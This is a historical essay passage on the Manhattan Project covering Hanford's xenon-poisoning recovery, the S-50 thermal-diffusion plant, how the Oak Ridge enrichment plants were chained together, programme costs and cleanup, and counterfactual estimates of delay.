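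The people at Hanford gave different accounts of how the problem was solved. Crawford Greenewalt, who led DuPont's technical work on the project, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* that he plotted the power readings that night on log-log paper, got a straight line and knew it had to be radioactive decay. (He must have meant semi-log paper, on which simple decay gives a straight line.) The physicist John Wheeler told Web of Stories, a collection of filmed interviews, that the timing implied a parent and a daughter nucleus with particular lifetimes, and that iodine and xenon on his wall chart fitted perfectly. Dale Babcock of DuPont recalled in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that three teams each calculated the behaviour of a different pair of nuclei. He said his team had the right pair but was so slow that Wheeler came over and finished the calculation in about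 fifteen minutes.

Adding uranium solved the problem because the extra slugs gave the reactor more neutrons to spare, and the loss to xenon was limited because each xenon atom can absorb only one neutron. The physicists predicted that the reactor would run at 14 megawatts with 1,000 loaded tubes and at 216 with all 2,004. In October the operators reached 17 megawatts with 1,003 tubes, 60 with 1,300 and 90 with 1,500. The last increase, to 250 megawatts, came partly from neutrons destroying impurities that had been absorbing them, which the physicists had also predicted. The B Reactor reached full power on 4 February 1945.

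The Metallurgical Laboratory originally specified 1,500 tubes. DuPont raised the number to 2,004 by filling in the corners of the stack, and some of the scientists complained that the company was being too cautious, according to Gosling. Wheeler credited the extra tubes to George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits a colleague named Worthington and says that adding a third to the capacity was normal practice in chemical engineering. The figures fit that explanation, since 2,004 is almost exactly a third more than 1,500.

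It is therefore unclear how far DuPont had foreseen the problem. Wheeler had warned that a fission product might absorb many neutrons, and the District says the designers knew this was possible. But nobody knew which fission product it would be or how strongly it would absorb them, and DuPont had added the extra tubes to guard against mistakes in general. DuPont had also fitted nine control rods where calculations called for about three. The operators needed the extra rods because a fully loaded reactor with no xenon in it had far more spare neutrons than the designers had planned for.

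Even without the extra tubes, Hanford could have produced some plutonium. With 1,500 tubes, the B Reactor ran steadily at 90 megawatts for most of November. Three reactors of that size would together have made about as much plutonium as one at full power, and somewhat more as the impurities burned away. DuPont would probably have had to build more reactors or accept a much slower supply of bombs.

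The B Reactor was already making plutonium during the recovery. According to the District's figures, operators removed the first 8.3 tons of uranium, containing an estimated 196 grams of plutonium, on 28 November. Gosling dates the first removal to Christmas Day, but the November date must be right, because the uranium slugs needed weeks in storage before separation and the separation plant started on 26 December.

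### The second and third reactors

The D and F reactors were close copies of the B Reactor, and their crews started before anyone knew about xenon.

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation marked out | 10 October 1943 | 6 December 1943 | 18 February 1944 |
| Loading began | 13 September 1944 | 5 December 1944 | 15 February 1945 |
| Began operating | 26 September 1944 | 17 December 1944 | 25 February 1945 |
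| All 2,004 tubes loaded | 28 December 1944 | 10 December 1944 | 19 February 1945 |
| Reached full power | 4 February 1945 | 11 February 1945 | 8 March 1945 |
| Days from excavation to operation | 352 | 377 | 373 |
| Days from operation to full power | 131 | 56 | 11 |

The D and F Reactors, copies of the B Reactor, took slightly longer to build than the original, mainly because of labour problems. The Manhattan District reports a serious shortage of pipefitters at the D Reactor in July and August 1944, and in October the managers took workers from both reactors to finish a separation plant. The B Reactor was only three weeks behind its requested completion date, mainly because some equipment arrived late. The D Reactor, due in mid-October, was not ready for loading until December. The F Reactor was on time, but the operators had not asked for it until mid-February.

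Almost all the time was saved during startup. The F Reactor's operators loaded it in four days and brought it to full power eleven days after it began operating, because they knew from the B Reactor how much uranium to load and how xenon would affect the reaction.

Building copies of the B Reactor also helped the staff load it fully. Before loading its last 500 or so tubes, they wanted to be sure that its safety rods could stop a full reactor that had lost its water. They tested this by loading all the D Reactor's tubes while it was dry, and only then loaded the rest of the B Reactor's tubes. The test was possible because crews had begun the D Reactor so early. If DuPont had waited for the B Reactor to start before digging the D Reactor's foundations, and construction had gone at the same pace, the D Reactor would have started in October 1945, after the war ended.

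Because the three reactors had the same design, they also shared any faults. Neutrons slowly made the graphite swell, which bent the tubes and pushed against the shielding. By 1946 the Manhattan District feared that all three reactors would wear out at about the same time if they kept running. That spring the operators shut down the B Reactor and kept it in reserve.

### Plutonium and the gun-type bomb

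The most important result from X-10 concerned plutonium itself more than reactor design. Early in 1944 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, received the first plutonium made in a reactor, which came from X-10. Until then physicists had worked with specks made in cyclotrons. The X-10 samples contained much more plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting.

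Plutonium-240 often splits on its own and releases neutrons. In the simple gun-type bomb that Los Alamos had been developing for plutonium, those neutrons would have started the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would have blown itself apart with little effect. Removing the plutonium-240 would have taken another isotope-separation plant. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 differ by only one unit of mass, compared with three for the uranium isotopes, so separating them would have been even harder than enriching uranium. In July 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave up on the plutonium gun.

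By then, according to Gosling, the B Reactor was almost complete, the D Reactor was about half built, and construction of the F Reactor had not begun. But surveyors had marked out the F Reactor's excavation in February, so some site work had probably been done.

In 1942 the project's leaders had started work on two bomb materials partly in case one would not explode. Plutonium could still explode, but only in a different kind of bomb. Los Alamos now gave priority to a second design it was already studying, called implosion, though nobody had shown that it would work. On 21 July Groves and Conant discussed Hanford with Greenewalt and his superior at DuPont, Roger Williams. If implosion succeeded, each bomb might need so little plutonium that two reactors would be enough, but if it failed, the wartime programme would have no use for any of the three. Groves and Conant did not trust the estimates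 enough to cancel even the F Reactor, so construction of all three continued.

X-10 had given Los Alamos more than six months' warning that its first design for a plutonium weapon could not work. Without X-10, Los Alamos would have had no reactor plutonium to test until Hanford's first batch was ready in February 1945, and would have spent those months on the wrong design. The implosion design that replaced it worked, and Hanford's plutonium was used in the test explosion in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August.

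## The thermal-diffusion plant and the joining of the enrichment processes, 1944–1945

In the spring of 1944 neither uranium plant at Oak Ridge was near its target. Y-12's first four Alpha racetracks had only just begun running together, and engineers were redesigning the Beta equipment. K-25 had no usable barrier, and Atomic Archive's *Question Marks* describes it as a potential white elephant in a project that was spending $100 million a month by mid-year. In July Los Alamos gave up on the plutonium gun, which left a uranium bomb as the only design its physicists trusted. To get more uranium-235 out of Y-12, Groves turned to thermal diffusion, which the programme's scientists had already rejected twice.

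### How a hot wall and a cold wall separate isotopes

A thermal-diffusion column consists of three long concentric pipes. Steam heats the innermost, nickel pipe. Liquid uranium hexafluoride fills a gap of about a quarter of a millimetre between the nickel pipe and a copper one, and water in the outer pipe cools the copper. The lighter molecules drift towards the hot wall, where the liquid rises, and the heavier ones towards the cold wall, where it sinks. The separation builds up as the liquid circulates, so a tall column separates far more than the sideways drift alone could.

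Philip Abelson, who developed the process for the Navy, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant* that one only had to fill the pipes, turn on the steam and water, and go away for three days.

How well a column separated the isotopes depended heavily on the width of the gap (Naval Research Laboratory, 1943). In a 36-foot column with a gap of 0.53 millimetres, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 was 2.3 per cent higher at the top than at the bottom. The difference rose to 10.6 per cent with a gap of 0.38 millimetres and 20.4 per cent with 0.21, but fell to 12.6 per cent with 0.14. The best of these columns separated the isotopes as much as about 60 perfect K-25 stages. It also used about 134 kilowatts of heat, because heat crosses a narrow gap quickly.

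One expert had predicted that such a column would take 100 years to settle. The column with the 0.38-millimetre gap took about two days.

### Why the Army passed it over

The Navy wanted enriched uranium for reactors to power submarines. Roosevelt, on Bush's advice, had excluded the Navy from the bomb project in March 1942, so Abelson worked apart from the Army's scientists, at Anacostia in Washington. Groves visited that September and thought the work lacked urgency. In December Abelson's team ran the first five of fourteen planned columns for two weeks without a stoppage, and on many days nobody touched a valve. Warren Lewis's review group saw the plant that month and recommended continuing the research.

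In January 1943 members of the scientists' executive committee estimated that a thermal-diffusion plant making a kilogram a day of 90 per cent uranium-235 would need 21,800 columns, 18 months of construction and about $33 million. The cost was low by the project's standards, but the plant would then have taken 600 days to reach equilibrium, so it could not have delivered anything before 1946.

The wait was long because a single process was to do all the enrichment. At the separation the committee assumed, 30.7 per cent per column, uranium would have had to pass through about 27 columns in series. Settling time grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it did in K-25, so 27 columns would take about 729 times as long as one. If one column takes a little under a day, the cascade takes about 600 days. Columns working in parallel, each enriching natural uranium slightly, would settle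 in days.

At least two people saw a use for slightly enriched uranium. Abelson's report proposed making large amounts of it for the reactor scientists in Chicago. Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer on the executive committee, suggested using a thermal plant in place of the lower stages of K-25. The committee rejected this idea, and in the autumn of 1943 the Army tried to stop supplying the Navy with uranium hexafluoride. The Army relented after someone pointed out that the Navy had developed the process for making the compound.

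Groves remembered this differently. Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), a blog post that reproduces passages from his memoir, quotes him saying that "No one was considering combining processes" and that, as far as he knew, Oppenheimer was the first to see the advantage. But Murphree had suggested combining them more than a year before Oppenheimer did, and in August 1943 the Army itself had settled for a K-25 that stopped at 36.6 per cent, which left another plant to finish the enrichment.

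Groves also wrote that a thermal plant working alone would have cost at least two billion dollars because of the steam it needed, about sixty times the 1943 construction estimate. The 1943 estimate was probably too low, but Abelson later put the cost of the 2,142-column plant at Oak Ridge at $25 million. At the same cost per column, 21,800 columns would have cost about $250 million. The settling time was a better reason than the cost for rejecting the plant.

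### Oppenheimer's suggestion

By early 1944 the Navy was building a larger pilot plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Abelson recalled being told to go one evening to the balcony of the Warner Theatre, where he met William Parsons, a naval officer working at Los Alamos. Abelson brought a summary of the project, and Parsons went back to New Mexico.

The Philadelphia plant had 102 columns, which the Navy planned to connect as a seven-step cascade producing a gram a day of 6 per cent uranium-235. Oppenheimer saw that the same columns, run in parallel, might produce 12 kilograms a day at 1 per cent. This was useless in a bomb but would be better feed for Y-12 than natural uranium. On 28 April he wrote to Groves that Y-12's output could rise by 30 or 40 per cent many months before K-25 was due to produce anything. Groves's memoir dates the suggestion to June, which is when he acted on it.

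Groves sent Murphree, Lewis and his scientific adviser Richard Tolman to Philadelphia on 1 June. They reported that Oppenheimer was right in principle but optimistic about the quantities, and that the Navy's plant would be too small to supply Y-12 even with two more units like the first. On 24 June Groves approved a full-scale plant at Oak Ridge, codenamed S-50.

### Twenty-one copies

S-50 was to have 21 copies of the Philadelphia unit, which the engineers called a rack, for a total of 2,142 columns, each 48 feet tall. Groves ordered exact copies wherever possible, and the builders often worked from field sketches instead of formal drawings. Copying was risky because nobody had yet run a complete rack when construction began at Oak Ridge in July. The Navy finished its own rack only that month, and Abelson had been running smaller groups of columns since 1942.

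Groves gave the job to the H. K. Ferguson Company of Cleveland, which had a record of finishing on time. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant* states that 21 firms turned down the assignment before Ferguson accepted, but it probably confuses the main contract with the order for columns. Only two of the 23 companies that heard the requirements for the columns agreed to make them. The diameter of each nickel tube had to be accurate to within 0.0003 inches.

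Accounts of the plant give several deadlines, most often 90 days. Groves's advisers expected construction to take six months. Groves gave Ferguson four, asked for the first operation within 75 days, and promised the Military Policy Committee a working plant by 1 January 1945. The historian Ray Smith tells a story in which the contractor protests that 90 days is impossible and Groves allows only 80.

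Groves approved the plant on 24 June, and he and a Ferguson representative collected the Navy's blueprints on 26 June. Ferguson's ninety-day deadline can hardly have started before then, and ninety days from 26 June was 24 September.

The K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* states that Ferguson broke ground on 6 July and completed the plant by Halloween, "just 69 days" later, but those dates are 117 days apart. The National Park Service counts the 69 days to 16 September, when S-50 began enriching uranium. Work therefore almost certainly started on 9 July.

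### Built in 90 days or working in 90 days

According to Groves's memoir, one-third of S-50 was complete and preliminary operation had begun after 69 days, although popular accounts often say that Ferguson completed the whole plant in that time. Ferguson therefore met the 75-day target for starting up but did not finish the plant within 90 days.

| Stage reached | Date | Days after work began |
|---|---|---|
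| First rack started, a third of the plant complete | 16 September 1944 | 69 |
| First product delivered to Y-12 | By 31 October 1944 | 114 |
| All racks installed | January 1945 | 176–206 |
| Ferguson's construction contract ended | 15 February 1945 | 221 |
| All 21 racks operating | March 1945 | 235–265 |
| A month's output at the full rate | June 1945 | 327–356 |

A rack in normal operation made about nine kilograms of product a day. In October 1944 S-50 produced 4.8 kilograms, about what one rack would normally make in half a day. In June 1945 it produced 5,770 kilograms, about what 21 racks would make in 30 days at the normal rate. The plant took 69 days to get working if October's output counts as working, and most of a year if only June's does.

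Leaks caused much of the delay. When the crew tried to start the first rack, steam escaped loudly and filled the air with vapour. The plant manager would normally have shut the rack down, but he was under such pressure to start that he carried on. Welders spent September and October repairing pipes, and leaks forced more shutdowns over the winter. The National Park Service reports that the plant had a higher accident rate than the other Oak Ridge plants, possibly because construction and operating crews were working in the same areas.

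On 2 September 1944 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Philadelphia plant, where some of S-50's future operators were training, and broke nearby steam pipes. The steam and the hexafluoride formed hydrofluoric acid, which killed Peter Bragg, a Navy engineer, and Douglas Meigs, who worked for the company that was to operate S-50. Nobody died at S-50 itself. Investigators blamed the cylinders, which were made of nickel-lined steel. The Navy could not get solid nickel ones because the Army had first claim on the metal. Groves stopped the training at Philadelphia, and Abelson and 15 of his staff moved to Oak Ridge to teach the operators there.

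Ferguson could copy the Navy's racks quickly partly because it did not have to build a steam source for them. S-50 stood beside K-25's power station, which was running long before K-25 had the barrier it needed to use the power. By the Navy's figures, 21 racks needed about 244 megawatts of heat, and the designers planned to use the station's entire output.

That arrangement lasted only while K-25 was behind schedule. As K-25's sections opened in 1945, they competed with S-50 for the station's output, and in February the Army approved a separate boiler plant for S-50. The plant used twelve surplus Navy boilers intended for destroyer escorts. It began operating on 13 July, and the builders finished work on 15 August, the day Japan announced its surrender.

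### From rivals to a series

The Army had kept its enrichment processes independent until it was reasonably sure that more than one would work. According to the Manhattan District's history of K-25's operation, nobody could tell which process would succeed, if any did, so each had to be able to do the job without the others.

Running the processes independently meant using each one even at levels of enrichment where it worked poorly. Thermal diffusion reached equilibrium quickly only when the enrichment was slight. Gaseous diffusion handled large quantities well but was hard to use for the highest enrichments. Calutrons could reach those levels, but when they were fed natural uranium, nearly all of the beam was uranium-238.

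S-50 sent its first small deliveries straight to Y-12 in the autumn of 1944. According to Atomic Archive's *Progress at Oak Ridge*, Kenneth Nichols, the head of the Manhattan District, worked out a complicated feed schedule that winter to get the most from all three processes. When K-25 started up in March 1945, S-50 began sending its product there instead of straight to Y-12. By April K-25 was producing uranium enriched to 1.1 per cent for Y-12.

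On 16 March the Army formally decided to integrate K-25 and Y-12 and cancelled the section that would have enriched K-25's product to 85 per cent. K-25 was already performing better than its designers had expected. They had planned for a kilogram of uranium-235 a day at 36.6 per cent and now predicted about one and a half. Operators could also draw more product at a lower enrichment, which suited a plant that no longer had to make the final material.

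Once K-25 was producing its richer grades, the series worked as follows.

| Plant | Uranium-235 in feed | Uranium-235 in product | Isotope ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-50 | 0.71 per cent | 0.89 per cent | 1.26 |
| K-25 | 0.89 per cent | About 23 per cent | 33 |
| Y-12 | About 23 per cent | About 89 per cent | 27 |

K-25 did not reach 23 per cent enrichment until the summer of 1945, so much of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb must have entered Y-12 at lower grades.

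### What richer feed gained

Suppose that a calutron's yield is proportional to the share of uranium-235 in its feed. A thousand industrial beams running on natural uranium, at 0.72 per cent, collect at most 150 grams of uranium-235 a day. With S-50's product they would collect:

150 × 0.89/0.72 = 185 grams

That is a gain of 24 per cent without any new calutrons. K-25's product of April 1945, enriched to 1.1 per cent, would raise the yield to 229 grams, a gain of 53 per cent. Oppenheimer's estimate of a 30 or 40 per cent gain is consistent with the same calculation for feed enriched to about 1 per cent.

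At 23 per cent uranium-235, the formula gives 32 times the natural yield, or 4.8 kilograms a day. Y-12 could not have gained that much, because K-25 did not produce nearly enough uranium-235 to supply a thousand beams at that grade. The more practical gain was that material this rich could skip the Alpha racetracks, whose own product was only 10 to 20 per cent uranium-235, and go straight to Beta.

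Richer feed also makes the product purer, since more uranium-235 reaches the collector while the amount of stray uranium-238 hardly changes. Smyth's official account gives the example of a plant that makes one gram a day of 40 per cent uranium-235 from natural uranium, and two grams at 80 per cent when the feed is twice as rich. This overstates the gain, because it implies four times as much uranium-235 from feed only twice as rich. If the uranium-235 doubled to 0.8 grams and the stray uranium-238 stayed at 0.6 grams, the plant would make 1.4 grams at 57 per cent.

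### How much time S-50 saved

The Department of Energy estimates that S-50 sped up the flow of bomb-grade uranium to Los Alamos by about a week, which the calculation above suggests is reasonable. With a 24 per cent higher yield, Y-12 could do in 29 days what would otherwise have taken 36, so a week's saving corresponds to about a month of running entirely on uranium enriched by S-50. S-50 ran at full output for little longer than that before the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb had to leave Oak Ridge. If its production in July and August matched June's, it made less than a third of its total of 25,630 kilograms before June. The comparison is rough because by then most of S-50's product was passing through K-25 first.

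Abelson recalled congressional testimony that S-50 had shortened the war by seven days. That goes well beyond saying that the plant delivered uranium a week sooner, because it assumes that Japan would have surrendered a week later if the uranium bomb had been a week late. The plutonium bomb dropped on 9 August, however, did not depend on Oak Ridge's uranium.

Groves wrote in his memoir that if he had appreciated what thermal diffusion could do, he would have started sooner, taken more time over the design and made the plant "much bigger and better", with an appreciable effect on output in June and July 1945. He was probably right that an earlier start would have helped. If work had begun in April 1944, when Oppenheimer wrote to him, and had gone at the same pace, S-50 would have reached full output around March 1945. Y-12 would then have had four months of fully enriched feed instead of one,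 which would have saved about four weeks if it could have used it all.

Starting in early 1943, when Murphree made his suggestion, would have been harder because K-25's power station did not yet exist, and the Army would have had to build boilers as well as columns. A much bigger plant would also have been short of steam in 1945, when S-50 was already competing with K-25 for it.

The Army closed S-50 in September 1945, but K-25 and Y-12 went on working in series for more than a year. K-27, the extension to K-25, joined them early in 1946. From August to October 1946 the plants together averaged about 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 a day. By then the operators had raised the diffusion plants' product to 60 per cent uranium-235, which was too enriched for Y-12 to handle but not enriched enough for Los Alamos. They raised it further, and in December K-25 and K-27 were making uranium of more than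 93 per cent at about the same daily rate without Y-12's calutrons. On 23 December Groves approved cutting Y-12's Beta operation to a single racetrack, which the Manhattan District expected to save more than $2 million a month.

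## What the programme cost and how much time it saved

The Manhattan Project had spent $1,889.6 million by the end of 1945. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission, divided the total by site and into "plant" and "operations". *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces their figures. Hewlett and Anderson did not define the two headings, but Wellerstein guesses that "plant" covers construction and other one-off purchases, and "operations" covers wages, electricity and other running costs.

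| Site or purpose | Total, $ million | Share | Plant | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512.2 | 27.1% | 458.3 | 53.9 |
| Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 477.6 | 25.3% | 300.6 | 177.0 |
| S-50, thermal diffusion | 15.7 | 0.8% | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | 156.0 | 8.3% | 101.2 | 54.8 |
| X-10 and its laboratories | 26.9 | 1.4% | 11.9 | 15.0 |
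| Hanford | 390.1 | 20.6% | 339.7 | 50.4 |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | 103.4 | 5.5% | 20.8 | 82.6 |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 3.9% | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 3.7% | 63.3 | 6.4 |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2.0% | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| Heavy-water plants | 26.8 | 1.4% | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Total | 1,889.6 | 100% | 1,382.0 | 507.6 |

The three uranium plants took 53 per cent of the money, Hanford 21 per cent and Los Alamos only 4 per cent. Y-12 cost about a third less to build than K-25, but its total cost was almost as high because much of it was for labour. According to the Department of Energy, Y-12 had almost 22,000 operators at its peak in August 1945. The figure for S-50 understates its cost because the plant used steam from K-25's power station.

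Gosling's total of $2.2 billion is about $300 million higher and probably includes spending in 1946. Neither figure covers the bombers. Brookings puts the cost of modifying 46 B-29s and training their crews at $76 million in 1996 prices, compared with $21.6 billion for the project itself. It puts the war's total cost to the United States at about $3.3 trillion, or some $73 billion a month, so the project cost about as much as nine days of the war.

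### Estimates and final costs

Gosling writes that in November 1941 Compton's committee thought $50–100 million would pay for separating enough uranium-235. The three plants that eventually separated it cost $770 million to build. Bush's report of December 1942 gave separate figures for most of the plants and left about $20 million for heavy water.

| Plant | Estimate of December 1942, $ million | Plant cost to end of 1945, $ million | Final cost divided by estimate |
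|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 150 | 458 | 3.1 |
| Plutonium reactors and separation | 100 | 340 | 3.4 |
| Electromagnetic separation | 10 | 301 | 30 |
| Heavy water | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |

K-25's overrun was worse than the table suggests, because the Army had cut the plant from 4,600 stages to 2,892. The cost per stage rose almost fivefold, from about $33,000 to $158,000, though the omitted stages were the smallest and would have been the cheapest. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* gives an estimate of $100 million and a final cost of $500 million. That comparison probably exaggerates the overrun, because the $500 million seems to include operating costs.

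Y-12 cost more than estimated mainly because the Army built far more of it than planned. The original $10 million estimate covered 110 cells, at about $91,000 each. By July 1945 the Alpha tanks alone held about 2,500 beams. Dividing the whole construction bill among those beams gives $120,000 each. If one beam counts as one cell, that is only a third above the estimate.

Hanford's three reactors could make roughly the 600 grams of plutonium a day assumed in the cost estimate, so most of Hanford's overrun came from higher costs for the same output. The heavy-water plants cost less than estimated. Heavy water was the only one of the four products that any factory had made in quantity before the war.

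Lawrence's early forecasts for the electromagnetic method were as poor as the cost estimates. In May 1942 he expected his laboratory to be making four grams of uranium-235 a day by the autumn. He also expected that a plant making 100 grams a day would deliver its first product within a year if work started at once. In February 1944 a full racetrack of 96 tanks was still averaging less than a gram a day.

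Bush's committee predicted the finishing date much more accurately than the cost. In December 1942 it thought bombs were possible in the first half of 1945, and the first one exploded on 16 July, about two weeks late. A crash programme is supposed to overrun on cost rather than time, and this one spent nearly four times the $500 million that Gosling says Roosevelt approved, or almost five times the roughly $400 million given in the committee's report.

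### What the plants did after the war

According to Gosling, Groves shut S-50 on 9 September 1945 and put Y-12's Alpha racetracks on standby the same month because K-25's product was now enriched enough to feed directly into the Beta racetracks. The builders still finished the fourth Beta building, on 30 November. Running Y-12 cost about $60 million in 1946, and by that December the diffusion plants could replace it.

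The Department of Energy writes that all nine Alpha racetracks and six of the eight Beta racetracks were dismantled by the end of 1946. Some of that dismantling probably happened later, since Groves approved the cut in Beta operations only on 23 December. The calutrons in the Beta 3 building survived, and according to the Nuclear Museum, operators used them from 1959 to 1998 to make more than 200 isotopes for medicine and other purposes.

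Gaseous diffusion became the only method the United States used to enrich uranium during the Cold War. The government added three more plants at Oak Ridge after K-27, and K-25 ran until 1964. K-25's builders had started with the power station partly because they could have sold it to the TVA if diffusion had failed. X-10 made radioisotopes for hospitals and industry from 1946 and closed in 1963, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*.

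Hanford went on making plutonium for decades after the war, but the graphite in its reactors was swelling, so in March 1946 the Army put the B Reactor in reserve and reduced the power of the other two to make them last. The Department of Energy explains that the most immediate worry was losing the supply of polonium, which Hanford's reactors also made. Plutonium bombs needed polonium to start the chain reaction, and half of any stock decays in 138 days, so a halt in production could have made the existing bombs useless within months.

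About 71 per cent of the money for building production plants went into K-25 and Hanford, which both kept operating into the Cold War. The heavy-water plants were purely a backup, which the project never needed. One of Hanford's three separation plants also ended up as a spare, since the operators used it only for training. Y-12 is harder to classify because most of it was scrap within about two years of the war's end, but every gram of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb had passed through its Beta racetracks.

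The uranium plants also served as insurance after the war. So many experienced people left Los Alamos that by 1946 the Army believed the laboratory could no longer keep plutonium bombs ready for use. As a stopgap it concentrated on the simpler gun-type bomb, which wasted uranium-235 but which the remaining staff could make.

### Costs outside the budget

The Army removed residents from its sites as quickly as it built on them. According to the Department of Energy, it took 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge and had removed most of the 1,000 families living there by mid-February 1943, just as digging began at Y-12. At Hanford it took about 400,000 acres. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works* dates the removal of most of the 1,500 residents to mid-July 1943.

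The Wanapum, who had fished and wintered along that stretch of the Columbia, lost the use of it too. So did the Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce, whose 1855 treaties had reserved their rights to fish and hunt in the region.

Some of the harm was immediate, like the two deaths at the Philadelphia pilot plant. Harm from radiation is much harder to count, because an illness may appear decades after the exposure. Hanford's separation plants released radioactive iodine into the air when operators dissolved used slugs. The releases were largest in the early years, when operators stored the slugs only briefly before dissolving them, so less of the iodine had decayed.

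People who later cleaned up the site have also fallen ill. Washington State passed a law in 2018 to help them claim compensation. OPB's *Nuclear weapons waste made workers sick* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy has since spent nearly $12 million fighting their claims.

The Hanford clean-up is by far the largest cost outside the budget. In April 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing it would cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion and take until 2086 (Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business, *Hanford cleanup to cost tens of billions more*, 2025). About $65 billion had already been spent. Since the 2022 estimate, the low end of the range had risen by $72 billion and the high end had fallen by about $44 billion. The next estimate is due in 2028.

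Hanford's underground tanks hold 54 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, blames part of the cleanup cost on a dispute between the Department of Energy and Washington State over how the rules apply to this waste. According to GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?*, commercial sites in Utah and Texas can accept physically similar waste without the costly treatment planned for most of Hanford's. The remaining bill for all 15 sites that the Department still has to clean up is $641–840 billion.

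Wellerstein puts Hanford's cost up to 1945 at $6.2 billion in 2012 prices. The lower clean-up estimate is about forty times that, even after adjusting for inflation since 2012. Most of the clean-up cost comes from the Cold War, when Hanford grew from three reactors to nine and ran for another four decades. But the wartime engineers began the practice of storing waste in tanks and leaving its treatment for later, which saved them time.

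### If the Army had built only one kind of plant

Each estimate below changes one decision and otherwise keeps the plants' actual working times. All measure delay from 6 August 1945, when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

If the programme had relied on plutonium alone, the delay would have been three days, because the Nagasaki bomb did not depend on the uranium plants. Dropping those plants would have freed about $1 billion and tens of thousands of workers. More pipefitters might have finished the D Reactor closer to its October date. But the first small shipments of plutonium from Hanford reached Los Alamos on 2 February 1945, and larger ones arrived by May, while the laboratory was still developing the implosion bomb. Construction workers could not have helped develop the bomb, so the extra money would probably have saved a few weeks at most.

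The $1 billion spent on the uranium plants looks wasted only because implosion worked, and nobody knew that it would when Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944. If the Army had started Y-12 only then, as a fallback, a uranium bomb would have arrived around the end of 1946, because more than 29 months actually passed between the start of digging at Y-12 and the Hiroshima bomb. Having Y-12 already running would therefore have saved about 16 months if implosion had failed.

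Y-12 would have taken longer without the diffusion plants. From April 1945, K-25 supplied feed that raised Y-12's potential yield by about 53 per cent. Without that feed, the work Y-12 did in the 115 days to late July would have taken 176 days, two months longer. K-25's feed became much richer in June. If it trebled Y-12's output in the last six weeks, the delay would have been about four months. On these estimates, the bomb would have been ready between October and December 1945.

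This assumes that the Army did not spend K-25's money on more calutrons. The $458 million spent building K-25 would have paid for one and a half more plants like Y-12, which could easily have made up the lost time. But those plants would also have needed about 22,000 more tons of silver and 33,000 more operators, and Y-12 was already using electronic tubes faster than suppliers could deliver them.

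K-25 alone would have been slowest, producing a bomb in February 1946, six months late. This estimate assumes that the Army kept to the original 4,600 stages and that crews added the other 1,708 at the rate they achieved in 1945. The last stage would then have started in December 1945, allowing two months for the cascade to settle and produce enough uranium for a bomb. The actual record overstates the delay, because the Army cancelled K-25's top section and was no longer in a hurry after the war. K-25 and K-27 first made bomb-grade uranium without Y-12 near the end of 1946, which would put the bomb in January 1947, 17 months late. Spending Y-12's money on K-25 would not have helped much, because the delays came from shortages of barrier and pumps.

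If Bush had backed only gaseous diffusion, the Lewis group's favourite in December 1942, he would have picked the slowest of the three methods. If he had chosen at random, he would have lost about five months on average, based on the middle of each range. Conant was about right when he guessed that one method might turn out six months or a year slower than another.

### If each stage had waited for the one before

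Overlapping the stages saved more time than running several methods side by side, at least for plutonium. If DuPont had waited for X-10 to run before starting to design Hanford, the B Reactor would have started at the end of June 1945. If the remaining work had then taken as long as it actually did, the first plutonium bomb would have been ready in May 1946, nine months later than it was.

In a stricter sequence, the builders would have finished all the design before any digging. Hanford's design took 25 months. If it had started in November 1943, when X-10 began to run, it would have ended in December 1945. The B Reactor took 352 days to build and start, and the Nagasaki bomb followed 317 days later. With those same intervals, the bomb would have come in October 1947.

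| Course taken | First bomb used | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium alone | 9 August 1945 | 3 days |
| Y-12 alone | October to December 1945 | 2–4 months |
| K-25 alone | February 1946 to January 1947 | 6–17 months |
| Plutonium alone, with design waiting for X-10 | May 1946 | 9 months |
| Plutonium alone, each stage finished before the next | October 1947 | 26 months |

The last figure is an upper limit. Designers who did not have to issue drawings to crews already on the site, or keep up with changing research, would probably have needed less than 25 months. They could also have finished the B Reactor's plans before those for the rest of Hanford. But both plutonium estimates assume that the money and staff would have stayed available for the extra time. Congress might well have slowed the work after Germany surrendered in May 1945, or after Japan surrendered, if it had done so without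 atomic bombs.

All these estimates also treat the plants as independent, but the plants shared suppliers, engineers and machinists. Building fewer plants would have shortened the queues at factories such as Thordarson's, so the delays from relying on one method might have been slightly shorter than estimated.

### Soviet and British plants as a check

After August 1945 everyone knew that a bomb could work, and Smyth's published account described in outline how the Americans had made the fissile material. The Soviet Union and Britain therefore faced much less doubt about the method, but both took longer to build a bomb than the United States had.

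| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to go ahead | December 1942 | August 1945 | January 1947 |
| First production reactor running | September 1944, after 21 months | June 1948, after 34 months | October 1950, after 45 months |
| First plutonium bomb tested | July 1945, after 31 months | August 1949, after 48 months | October 1952, after 69 months |

Counting from January 1947 makes the British programme look faster than it was, because the government had approved a production reactor more than a year before it formally decided to make a bomb.

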